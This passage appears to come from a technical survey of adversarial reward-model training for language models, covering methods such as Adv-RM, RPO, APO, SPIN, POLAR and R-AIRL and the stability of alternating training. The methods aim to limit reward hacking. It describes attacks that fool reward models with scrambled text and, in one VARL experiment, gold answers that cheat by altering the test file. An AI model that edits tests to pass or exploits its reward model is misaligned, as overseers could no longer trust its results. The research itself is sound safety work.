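Nobody labels the attacker's answers in Adv-RM, which instead assumes that an answer is bad if two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. APO assumes that a gold answer is better than the policy's, and this becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Adv-RM's assumption doesn't have this problem, because its attacker is trained to find bad answers.

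Bukharin and colleagues checked the assumption in their simulated test. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore mostly noise unless it is extreme. Human annotators also compared 50 pairs for each of the three leading reward models. They found the attacker's answer worse in 100% of pairs for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the largest. If the pairs used for training are similar, up to about a fifth of their labels could be wrong or arbitrary.

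The errors may also not be random. With $\lambda$ near 10, the attacker gets the most reward for answers that $R_2$ scores very low. If $R_2$ wrongly gives a good answer a low score, that answer enters the training data as a rejected one, and the new reward model learns the mistake. If both models overrate a bad answer, the attacker gets little reward for it and the flaw survives, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In the simulated test, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, so the attack would have missed any bias they both learned from that data.

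In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) corrupt an existing answer by scrambling characters and words, swapping tokens or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model whenever the corrupted copy outscores the original. A corrupted copy is almost never better than the original, so no human needs to compare the two. They combine these penalties with training on small perturbations of the vectors that represent each token.

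The combined training made a 3-billion-parameter reward model harder to fool, but only with some attacks. With up to 512 rounds of editing, an attack that scrambles characters and words succeeded 63% of the time, down from 93%. An attack that uses a language model to propose plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another, and no method was fully robust.

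Even this partial protection improved the policy. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against an ordinary reward model and against one with medium-strength combined training. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the policy from the combined-training reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant, and the preferred policy also moved less from its starting point. A reward model with stronger adversarial training fitted held-out human pairs slightly worse than the ordinary one but still produced a better policy. As in the Cooper experiments, accuracy on existing answers did not predict how well a reward model would work in training.

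### Assuming the worst plausible reward

Finding flaws one by one will always miss some. A more general defence is to train the policy for the least favourable of the many reward models that fit the same human preference pairs. If those pairs contain little about apologies, some of these models will favour apologies and others will penalise them, so the policy gains nothing by apologising.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn this idea into the objective

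$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\; \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_\pi) - r(x,y_{\text{base}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + L_{\text{BT}}(r)$$

Here $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human pairs, and $y_{\text{base}}$ is an answer from a fixed baseline, such as the preferred answers in those pairs. For a given policy, the minimisation selects a reward model that fits the pairs well but gives the policy as small an advantage over the baseline as possible. The constant $\eta$ controls the trade-off between the two. Without the baseline, the reward model could lower every score by the same amount without changing the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on differences between scores.

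This looks like another two-network game, but three steps remove the reward model:

1. Swap the order, so that the reward model is chosen first and the policy responds. This is valid only under conditions discussed below.
2. Solve for the policy. As in the derivation of RARO, the best response to a reward $r$ is $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the best achievable value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. What remains is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_{\text{base}})] + L_{\text{BT}}(r)$.
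3. Write the reward in terms of that policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z$ terms cancel in the first part. They also cancel in $L_{\text{BT}}$, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

Dropping a constant leaves a loss for the policy alone:

$$L(\pi) = \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y_{\text{base}}|x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

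The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the baseline answers, and the second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Developers had already combined the two losses, and the derivation gives a reason to expect the combination to limit overoptimization.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only human judgment is that the first is better than the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the policy never gives the second answer, however it divides its probability between the other two, so the policy could give the third and worst answer half the time. Fine-tuning on the preferred answer prevents this by making the policy always give the first.

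RPO's measured gains are small. In 150 comparisons for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, RPO beat DPO 56% and 54% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, margins that chance could explain. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO did prevent much of the drop that DPO causes in the probability of preferred answers, but its fine-tuning term raises that probability directly.

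### APO as a worst-case method

The game in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO) is closely related. If gold answers serve as the baseline and APO's limit on misfit to human preferences becomes a penalty, APO's objective is the one above with the minimum and maximum swapped. APO's preference anchor corresponds to $L_{\text{BT}}$. Among the reward models that fit the human pairs, both methods search for the one that gives the policy the smallest advantage over the baseline.

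Solving the game exactly would produce a policy trained with DPO on the human pairs and fine-tuned on the gold answers, with no alternation between networks. APO as implemented only approximates this game, and it also uses the reward model on prompts that have no gold answers, where the reward model might help. The derivation still strengthens the case for running the control missing from APO's experiments, which would take a single training run with the combined loss.

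### When the minimum and maximum can be swapped

The result can depend on whether the policy or the reward model is chosen first. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and only two reward models fit the data. One gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and the other does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy chosen first to do well under both models should give each answer half the time, which guarantees an average score of 0.5. If the order is swapped and the reward model chosen first is the one that favours A, the best policy always answers A. That policy appears to earn 1 but would earn 0 under the other reward model.

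The problem disappears if the reward model can also be the average of the two, which scores both answers 0.5. This average is then the least favourable reward model, and the value is 0.5 whether the policy or the reward model is chosen first. A KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives both answers equally often then selects the even mixture.

Liu and colleagues' theorem requires something similar. The set of reward models must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. For any two reward models in the set and any weighting of them, the set must also contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of their objectives under every policy. Linear reward models on fixed features meet this second condition because a weighted average of two linear functions is linear.

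The theorem behind RPO assumes that if two reward models are in the allowed class, some model in that class produces the average of their scores. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their scores, and a network of the same size may be unable to reproduce the averaged scores. A very large network might come close, but training could still stop short of the optimum. When its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ human comparisons, provided that those comparisons cover the answers of the policy it is measured against. The theorem motivates using RPO on language models, but its guarantee doesn't carry over to them.

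In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) criticise APO's order of optimisation. They argue that the policy can still exploit errors in the current model's reward estimate because it maximises that estimate. The order would not matter if the reward models formed a suitable set and training solved the game exactly, so the criticism applies mainly to neural networks and incomplete training, which is the situation developers face.

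Their own method, AdvPO, keeps the original order and makes the minimisation easy. It freezes the reward model and treats only the weights of its last layer, $\phi$, as uncertain, so the score is a linear function of the features that the rest of the network computes. Let $g$ be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference answers. The lowest plausible advantage over the reference answers is then

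$$\hat\phi^{\top} g \;-\; b\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

where $\hat\phi$ holds the trained weights, $M$ summarises the features of the answers in the preference data, and $b$ sets the size of the plausible region. In one dimension, with $g = 1$ and $b = 2$, the penalty is 0.2 if the data cover that direction well ($M = 100$) and 1 if they cover it poorly ($M = 4$). The policy can therefore move freely in ways that the human data have covered, but pays for moving in other ways.

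Zhang and colleagues compared the results using GPT-4 together with human labelling. On summaries of Reddit posts, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. Some of that lead came from the reference answers. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, and on the Helpful and Harmless data it won 35.5% and lost 25%. These gains are larger than RPO's. However, AdvPO assumes that the frozen features are sound, so it can't protect against flaws in them.

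*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) trains the policy against the least favourable reward model among those that fit the preference data nearly as well as possible. The method has guarantees for linear reward models, but Jia describes the problem as generally intractable with neural networks. The practical version is still joint training, because it alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. It collects new preference labels from GPT-4 throughout.

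With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Jia's method averaged 57.1% on five benchmarks, compared with at most 50.8% for other methods that also kept generating new training data. Without the preference term in its loss, Jia's reward model failed to learn effectively, much as APO's did worse without its anchor. These results support using worst-case rewards, but they are also evidence that alternating training can work when it has a steady supply of labels.

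### Building the discriminator into the policy

SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) removes the separate discriminator by deriving one from the policy. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with the adversarial game. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt that has a gold answer. A discriminator $f$ learns to score the gold answers higher, using the logistic loss $\ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$ on the score gap. The next policy maximises $f$ minus a KL penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from $\pi_t$. The optimal next policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$.

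Now suppose the discriminator can only take the form

$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$$

for some language model $\pi_\theta$. Substituting this into the best response gives $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the discriminator therefore produces the next policy directly, and the whole round reduces to one loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{gold}}|x)}{\pi_t(y_{\text{gold}}|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

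This is DPO with the gold answer as the preferred one, the policy's own answer as the rejected one, and a reference model that changes every round.

If a round reaches its optimum, the new policy satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,\Big(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\Big)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the gold answers. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 10% of the gold answers and 40% of the policy's. With $\lambda = 2$, its share of the policy's answers falls to 21% after one round, 15% after two and 12% after three. Training stops when the policy matches the gold distribution. At that point any discriminator has an average score gap of zero, and since $\ell$ is convex, no change to the policy can bring the average loss below $\ell(0)$, the value it already has. Chen and colleagues note that the fixed examples therefore set a ceiling on performance. SPIN has no human preference data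 that could take the policy beyond its examples.

The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on 200,000 chat dialogues, and reused 50,000 of those dialogues as the gold examples. An OpenAI model had generated the dialogues, so the examples again came from a stronger model. Over four rounds, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1. Two more epochs of plain fine-tuning on all 200,000 dialogues added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN had overtaken a DPO model trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs.

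In early 2024, SPIN's results were good evidence that a model's own answers can make existing examples more useful. Later work, such as SGALM, has used SPIN mainly as a baseline. Like APO's, SPIN's gains shrank in later rounds, which raises doubt about how much those rounds add.

### Pretraining a discriminator and then freezing it

POLAR, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, keeps a separate discriminator but never trains it against the policy it will score. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first teach a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. They take two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, from one model and a third, $b$, from another, all to the same prompt, and minimise

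$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

The reward model receives a reference answer and a candidate answer and scores how similar the models that wrote them are. Because the label depends only on which model wrote each answer, pretraining needs no human judgment, and the data can come from a large pool of models.

POLAR uses human labels afterwards. Annotators rank three answers from one model, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the best than the worst is. The reward model's weights then stay fixed, and during PPO it compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer to the same prompt. These reference answers serve as gold answers, so POLAR needs one for every training prompt.

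With the 7-billion-parameter POLAR reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional reward model, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6. However, the conventional reward models scored answers without references, which makes the comparison unequal. The researchers separated the effects with another 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3:

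| Training of InternLM3 | Average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| PPO, reward model without references or pretraining | 59.7 |
| PPO, reward model with references only | 60.8 |
| PPO, reward model with references and pretraining (POLAR) | 63.2 |

Pretraining contributed 2.4 points and the reference answers contributed about 1. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers had no benefit. This is strong evidence that a fixed discriminator can make better use of examples than fine-tuning does, and that some of the discriminator's ability can come from models other than the policy.

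There is less evidence on reward hacking. Pretraining on many models' answers should make a new policy's answers less unfamiliar to the reward model, but the final benchmark scores don't measure how long the policy could train before it found a weakness. Dou and colleagues also found that their 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter reward models predicted human preferences about equally well, yet training against the larger one produced better policies. A developer choosing between frozen reward models would therefore have to train a policy against each one, and continue well past the point where scores first level off.

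## Does the discriminator measure human preference or resemblance to the examples?

POLAR's developers built their reward model to measure resemblance. APO, GAD and RARO treat their reward models' scores as a measure of quality, although those models are trained only to tell gold answers from the policy's. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma and colleagues at Meta give a short proof of what a discriminator learns from this task in the ideal case.

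### What the best discriminator learns

For a single prompt with a finite number of possible answers, the gold source writes answer $i$ with probability $g_i$, and that answer appears among the negatives with probability $q_i$. The discriminator gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on random pairs of a gold answer and a negative.

1. Pick any two answers, $i$ and $j$. Only two kinds of pair involve both. In a share $g_i q_j$ of all pairs, $i$ is the gold answer and $j$ the negative. In a share $g_j q_i$, it is the other way round.
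2. Let $d = r_i - r_j$ be the score gap. These pairs contribute $g_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + g_j q_i \log(1+e^{d})$ to the loss.
3. This expression has a single minimum, where its slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives $e^d = g_i q_j / (g_j q_i)$, or $d = \log(g_i/q_i) - \log(g_j/q_j)$.
4. The same condition holds for every other pair of answers, and one formula satisfies them all:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{g(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

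GRPO's baseline cancels the constant $c(x)$, leaving the log ratio of an answer's probability under the gold source to its probability among the negatives. Human preference can affect this score only through the choice of gold answers. If the gold answers and the negatives are honest equally often, honesty adds nothing to the score, however much people care about it, while a harmless habit that is more common in the gold answers can add a great deal.

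The theorem assumes unlimited data, a discriminator that can represent any set of scores, and two sources that could each write every answer. Real training usually has one gold answer per prompt, so the discriminator must generalise from features that recur across prompts. It may rely on easily detected differences and miss subtler ones. The theorem also allows negatives from any source, but the reward depends on that source, so mixing in the policy's older answers changes the reward.

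### Where the game comes to rest

When the negatives come from the current policy $\pi_t$, the ideal reward is $\log(g/\pi_t)$. The reverse KL divergence from the policy to the gold source is the average of $\log(\pi/g)$ over the policy's answers, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)} + \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)$$

The second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one. At the current policy, the first sum is the negative of the gradient of the average reward. A small plain policy-gradient step therefore moves the policy in the direction that reduces this divergence fastest. The step must be small because a policy trained to convergence against one fixed discriminator would always give the answer with the highest ratio.

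A toy experiment by Ye and colleagues fits this account. The teacher's probability distribution over ten outcomes had several separate peaks, but the student could represent only a single peak. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a peak the student could reach.

Once the policy matches the gold source, every answer has the same score, so the reward no longer favours any of them. RAL replaces the log ratio with the judge's probability, which also levels off at one half. In the multiplication experiment, Bou and colleagues saw the judge's accuracy fall towards 50% as the policy improved.

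A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ moves the resting point. The policy stops changing when $\log g - \log\pi - \beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi \;\propto\; g^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

The optimal-policy formula that Cai and colleagues use to derive RARO gives the same result if the reward is $\log(g/\pi)$. Weakening the penalty then only brings the policy closer to the gold source, whereas in ordinary RLHF it lets the policy optimize a fixed reward further. GAD sets the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.001, so in theory its policy should match the gold source almost exactly.

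Training with GRPO follows this formula only approximately. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO converges to a different kind of policy from the one the standard formula predicts, partly because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. When there are only two possible answers, this division removes the size of the score gap, so GRPO favours the higher-scoring answer as strongly for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 2. Small errors in the discriminator's scores can therefore have a large effect close to the gold source, where the true gaps are tiny.

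### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The gold source writes A 80% of the time, and the policy writes it with probability $p$. The pairs with gold A and policy B make up a share $0.8(1-p)$ of the total, and those with gold B and policy A make up $0.2p$. By the theorem, A's lead over B in score is

$$\ln\frac{0.8\,(1-p)}{0.2\,p}$$

Now add APO's preference anchor, the loss on human preference pairs. People prefer A in 70% of comparisons, half of the human pairs compare A with B, and the two losses have equal weight. The other human pairs compare A with A or B with B, so they say nothing about the gap. The human data add $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ to the evidence for A and 0.15 to the evidence for B, and the gap becomes

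$$\ln\frac{0.8\,(1-p)+0.35}{0.2\,p+0.15}$$

| Policy's share of A | Score gap without anchor | Score gap with anchor | Score gap from human pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 95% | −1.56 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

All three reward models score A above B while the policy rarely writes A. When the policy writes A 80% of the time, the discriminator without an anchor scores the two equally, and at 95% it scores B higher, although people's preferences have not changed. It would then train the policy to give the worse answer more often. With the anchor, A still scores higher, so the policy can go beyond imitating the examples.

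How far beyond depends on the human data. Let $w$ be the weight of the human loss, $h$ the share of human pairs that compare A with B, and $a$ the share of those in which people choose A. The gap closes when the policy's share of A reaches

$$p = g_A + w\,h\,(2a-1)$$

In this example that is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the policy would eventually always write A. Halving the weight of the human loss would lead it to write A 90% of the time. A KL penalty also keeps the policy from always writing A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A 20% of the time, the policy would settle at about 76% without the anchor and 87% with it.

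Even with an anchor, the score depends on the current policy as well as on human preference. The human pairs alone give a constant gap of 0.85, while the anchored gap falls from 1.65 to 0.14 as the policy changes. The adversarial pairs make the score overstate people's preference for A at first and understate it later.

### What happens without the preference anchor

The Tencent team tested the anchor's importance in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* by training a reward model without it, which reduces APO to a version of GAIL. They trained another that kept the anchor but maximised the raw score gap between gold and policy answers instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. The table shows how well each reward model predicted human choices on the 4,700 test pairs after one round.

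| Training data | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and policy answers only | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Human pairs only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Both (APO) | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Both, with the raw score gap | 63.94% | 0.067 |

Without the human-preference anchor, the reward model still predicted human preferences well above chance. By learning only to distinguish GPT-4's answers from Alpaca's, it learned about half as much about what people prefer as the ordinary reward model did from 20,000 human pairs. Combining the two sources of data worked better than using either alone, so resemblance to GPT-4 contains some information about preference that the human pairs lacked. Training on the raw score gap, which has no upper bound, lost most of that benefit.

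The calibration error is expected given the theorem. When the policy in the two-answer example writes A 20% of the time, the gap of 2.77 corresponds to a 94% chance that people prefer A, but the true chance is 70%. A discriminator's confidence reflects how easily it can tell the sources apart, which can differ greatly from how strongly people prefer one answer.

The Tencent team judged that the reward model without an anchor was too poor to use for aligning a policy. This is strong evidence for the anchor in APO, but weaker evidence against learning from examples in general. The test pairs came from neither GPT-4 nor Alpaca, so the discriminator had to judge answers unlike those it had trained on. It also started from a LLaMA model with no instruction tuning, unlike the discriminators in GAD and RARO.

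### When resemblance is a good guide to quality

RARO's critic had no human preference data either, but it nearly matched a verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check. It did not come as close on DeepMath. The theorem helps explain why some tasks suit a discriminator so well. If a question has one correct answer and the gold source always gives it, then once the policy has learned the format, its answers differ from the gold answers only in correctness, so measuring resemblance also measures quality.

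The discriminator must also be able to detect that difference. When Cai and colleagues stopped RARO's critic from reasoning before giving its verdict, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, a policy trained with the discriminator but without the unit tests learned to make small edits, but not correct ones.

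In the multiplication task, the judge's scores also tracked how far a wrong product was from the right one, and Bou and colleagues found that larger judges did this better. An ideal judge would give every wrong product a probability of zero, as a verifier does. Real judges can't multiply perfectly, so they give a near miss a higher probability than an answer that is far off, and in this case that limitation makes the reward more informative.

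On Countdown-Code, where a correct answer need not match the reference, the judge could still distinguish the policy's answers from the reference answers throughout training. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect differences between correct answers, and the policy improved anyway. Scoring some correct answers higher than others does little harm if correct answers still score higher than wrong ones on average.

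Chat gives the discriminator many more such differences to use. In RAL's checkable tasks, larger judges generally produced better policies. But when Ye and colleagues replaced GAD's 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one, the 3-billion-parameter student's score on LMSYS fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A larger discriminator did not help the 7-billion-parameter student either. Ye and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two networks. Another possible reason is that, in chat, a discriminator can get better at recognizing GPT-5-Chat's writing without getting better at judging answers. Measuring how often each discriminator agrees with people choosing between two student answers would help to separate these explanations.

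Another RAL experiment shows how readily a discriminator transfers properties of the examples that the prompt never requested. The prompt asked only for a credible research-paper abstract, but all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The policy learned to write almost nothing but biomedical abstracts, while keeping roughly its original variety within that field. This is useful if the developer chose the examples for their topic, but training would transfer the topic just as readily if it were an accident of how the developer collected them.

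Evaluations can also measure resemblance instead of quality. In RAL's grant experiment, five language models also tried to identify the generated abstracts. They mistakenly picked the real one about 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the policy before training. The generated abstracts became much more realistic, but the evaluators weren't asked which abstract proposed better research. GAD's human evaluation did compare quality, so it is better evidence that resemblance can help a weaker model.

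### Separating quality from style

One remedy is to change what counts as a positive or negative example. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) do this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to address the style problem that Sun and van der Schaar warned about. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from experts' written reasoning and labels solutions as follows.

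| Solution | Usual label | R-AIRL's label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's solution | Positive | Positive |
| Expert's solution with an error inserted | Not used | Negative |
| Policy's solution with the expert's final answer | Negative | Positive |
| Policy's solution with a different final answer | Negative | Negative |

Both the policy's style and the expert's now appear among the positives and the negatives. If a style is equally common in both groups, the log ratio for that style is zero, and the discriminator has to rely on differences in the reasoning. This also removes the penalty for solving a problem differently from the expert.

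R-AIRL with one score for the whole solution raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K to 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Across three models and three datasets, the best of three R-AIRL versions beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but choosing the best version for each case biases the comparison in R-AIRL's favor.

Testing reward models on a different policy gives better evidence that they measure more than the style of a single policy. Fanconi and colleagues used reward models they had trained with other language models, often on other datasets, to choose among 16 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen model. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 points. A discriminator that had only learned to recognise the original policy's writing would be unlikely to improve another model's accuracy.

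The new labels don't guarantee a good reward. When the discriminator scored every token, the same Qwen model reached only 38.4% on GSM8K, and on another dataset the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. The labels also depend on comparing final answers. This comparison serves much the same purpose as an external verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as learning without one. It would be hard to apply to a poem or a piece of advice, where two good answers may have nothing in common.

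### When the gold answers are flawed or the policy overtakes them

Nothing in the discriminator's training indicates which features of the gold answers are mistakes. Suppose the gold answers contain a recognisable kind of error 5% of the time and the policy makes it only 1% of the time. The ideal discriminator then scores the error $\ln(0.05/0.01) - \ln(0.95/0.99)$, or 1.65, above the correct answer, so training makes the policy err more often. Systematic errors, such as a teacher's habitual overconfidence, are more dangerous than random slips because they share a pattern that the discriminator can easily learn and then reward the policy for imitating.

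APO's stock refusals are an extreme case. Suppose a third of the gold answers to a harmful prompt use the same text, and the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing it. The ideal score for that text is $\ln(333{,}333)$, about 12.7, before adding the constant. A thoughtful refusal in the policy's own words would score far lower because the gold source never writes it. The anchor reduces this distortion only to the extent that the human pairs include relevant comparisons. In the two-answer example, if the gold source wrote the better answer only 20% of the time, the policy would end up writing it 40% of the time with the same anchor.

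Damani and colleagues deliberately used flawed examples in VARL's Countdown-Code experiment, where 10% of the gold answers cheated by altering the test file. An ideal discriminator would favour cheating whenever the policy cheated less than 10% of the time, yet the trained policy cheated only about 1% of the time. The discriminator may have distinguished the policy's cheating from the cheating in the examples, or generalised from the honest majority. A real discriminator can therefore be less faithful to its examples than the theorem predicts, which was an advantage in this experiment.

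A policy can also surpass its teacher to some extent without an anchor. GAD's largest student did, and so did an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, which outscored its teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on two of four test sets. Answer length may be one reason. Another may be that reverse KL lets a student omit the teacher's occasional bad answers, which can raise the student's average score. But reverse KL does not reward the student for writing something better than anything the teacher writes.

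A discriminator can recognise an answer by its unusual quality as easily as by its faults. RARO's tie option protects a policy that equals the experts, but not one that is visibly better, because the critic still earns its full reward only by picking the expert's answer. This was not yet a problem for poetry, where GPT-5 preferred the human poem in about three quarters of comparisons. If people preferred the policy's answers half the time, the label "gold is better" would be wrong as often as right. Developers could check for this by having people periodically compare a sample of gold and policy answers during training. If the policy had caught up, they could replace the gold answers, give more weight to human preference pairs, or stop training.

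## Does alternating training stay stable?

Once the policy matches the gold source, an ideal discriminator scores every answer equally and its reward stops changing the policy. Training may never reach that point, because each update to one network changes the other's objective, and both can keep changing without settling. The conditions for swapping the minimum and the maximum concern whether the game has a solution, but alternating updates may fail to find a solution even if one exists.

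### A game with two numbers

Training can fail to settle even when each network has only one parameter. Suppose the policy's answers are longer than the gold ones by $u$ on average, and the discriminator scores an answer by multiplying its length by a weight $d$. The average score gap between policy and gold answers is $d\,u$, which is the quantity in APO's min-max game without the two constraints. The policy's updates raise this gap and the discriminator's updates lower it. If both networks take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, $u$ becomes $u + h\,d$ and $d$ becomes $d - h\,u$.

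The only equilibrium is $u = d = 0$, where the lengths match and the discriminator ignores length. Squaring the new values and adding them gives

$$(u + h\,d)^2 + (d - h\,u)^2 = (1 + h^2)(u^2 + d^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.5$, the distance grows by 12% per step and about threefold in ten steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it.

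Now suppose each step also shrinks the discriminator's weight by a fraction $hk$, so the new weight is $(1-hk)\,d - h\,u$. If $k$ is below 2, the distance is multiplied in the long run by $\sqrt{1 - hk + h^2}$ per step, the square root of the update matrix's determinant. This factor is below 1 whenever $k$ exceeds $h$. With $h = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, ten steps reduce the distance to about a quarter of its starting value.

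| Step | $u$, no damping | $d$, no damping | Distance | $u$, $k=1$ | $d$, $k=1$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.06 |
| 4 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 1.56 | 0.00 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 6 | −1.83 | −0.69 | 1.95 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 8 | −2.06 | 1.31 | 2.44 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −0.23 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

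The policy's answers start one unit too long, so the discriminator's weight on length turns negative and the answers get shorter. Without damping, the weight is close to its most negative value when the lengths match, between the third and fourth steps, so the answers become too short. Damping keeps the weight small enough for the overshoot to die out.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, used a game of this kind to show that ordinary GAN training does not always converge. They proved that simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. When the two networks took turns, they circled the equilibrium without approaching it, even with different learning rates. Penalising the discriminator's gradient, which in this example amounts to shrinking $d$, made training converge. Wasserstein GANs, which limit how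 steep the discriminator can be, did not always converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update.

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied a loss of the same form as GAD's, which compares each generated sample with a real one. They proved that training with this loss alone does not always converge, but that a gradient penalty on either the real or the generated samples makes it converge if it starts near equilibrium, which is a strong assumption. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image, training with a penalty on real images alone diverged early. Penalties on both real and generated images kept it stable, and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds, compared with 693 under the classic GAN loss with the same penalties.

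A gradient penalty needs the derivative of the score with respect to the input, which exists for pixels but not for tokens. Developers could apply it to the vectors that represent tokens, but GAD, RARO and VARL rely on other sources of damping. One is ordinary variation between answers. If the policy and the gold source both write answers of many lengths with the same average, a discriminator that favours short answers will rank many pairs wrongly, and the Bradley-Terry loss will pull the discriminator's weight on length back towards zero. This only works if the two sources overlap. Mescheder and colleagues trace the instability to data that occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible samples, in which case the sources overlap little. Answer lengths overlap widely between models, but a teacher's characteristic phrases may not.

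APO's preference anchor should also damp the game by pulling $d$ towards $d^*$, the value that best fits human judgments. The two-number game then settles at $u = k\,d^*$, slightly beyond the gold answers in the direction people prefer. A KL penalty damps the policy's side instead. GAD and RARO weight it at only 0.001. VARL omits it for bug fixing, but Damani and colleagues found that Llama policies did not train stably without it.

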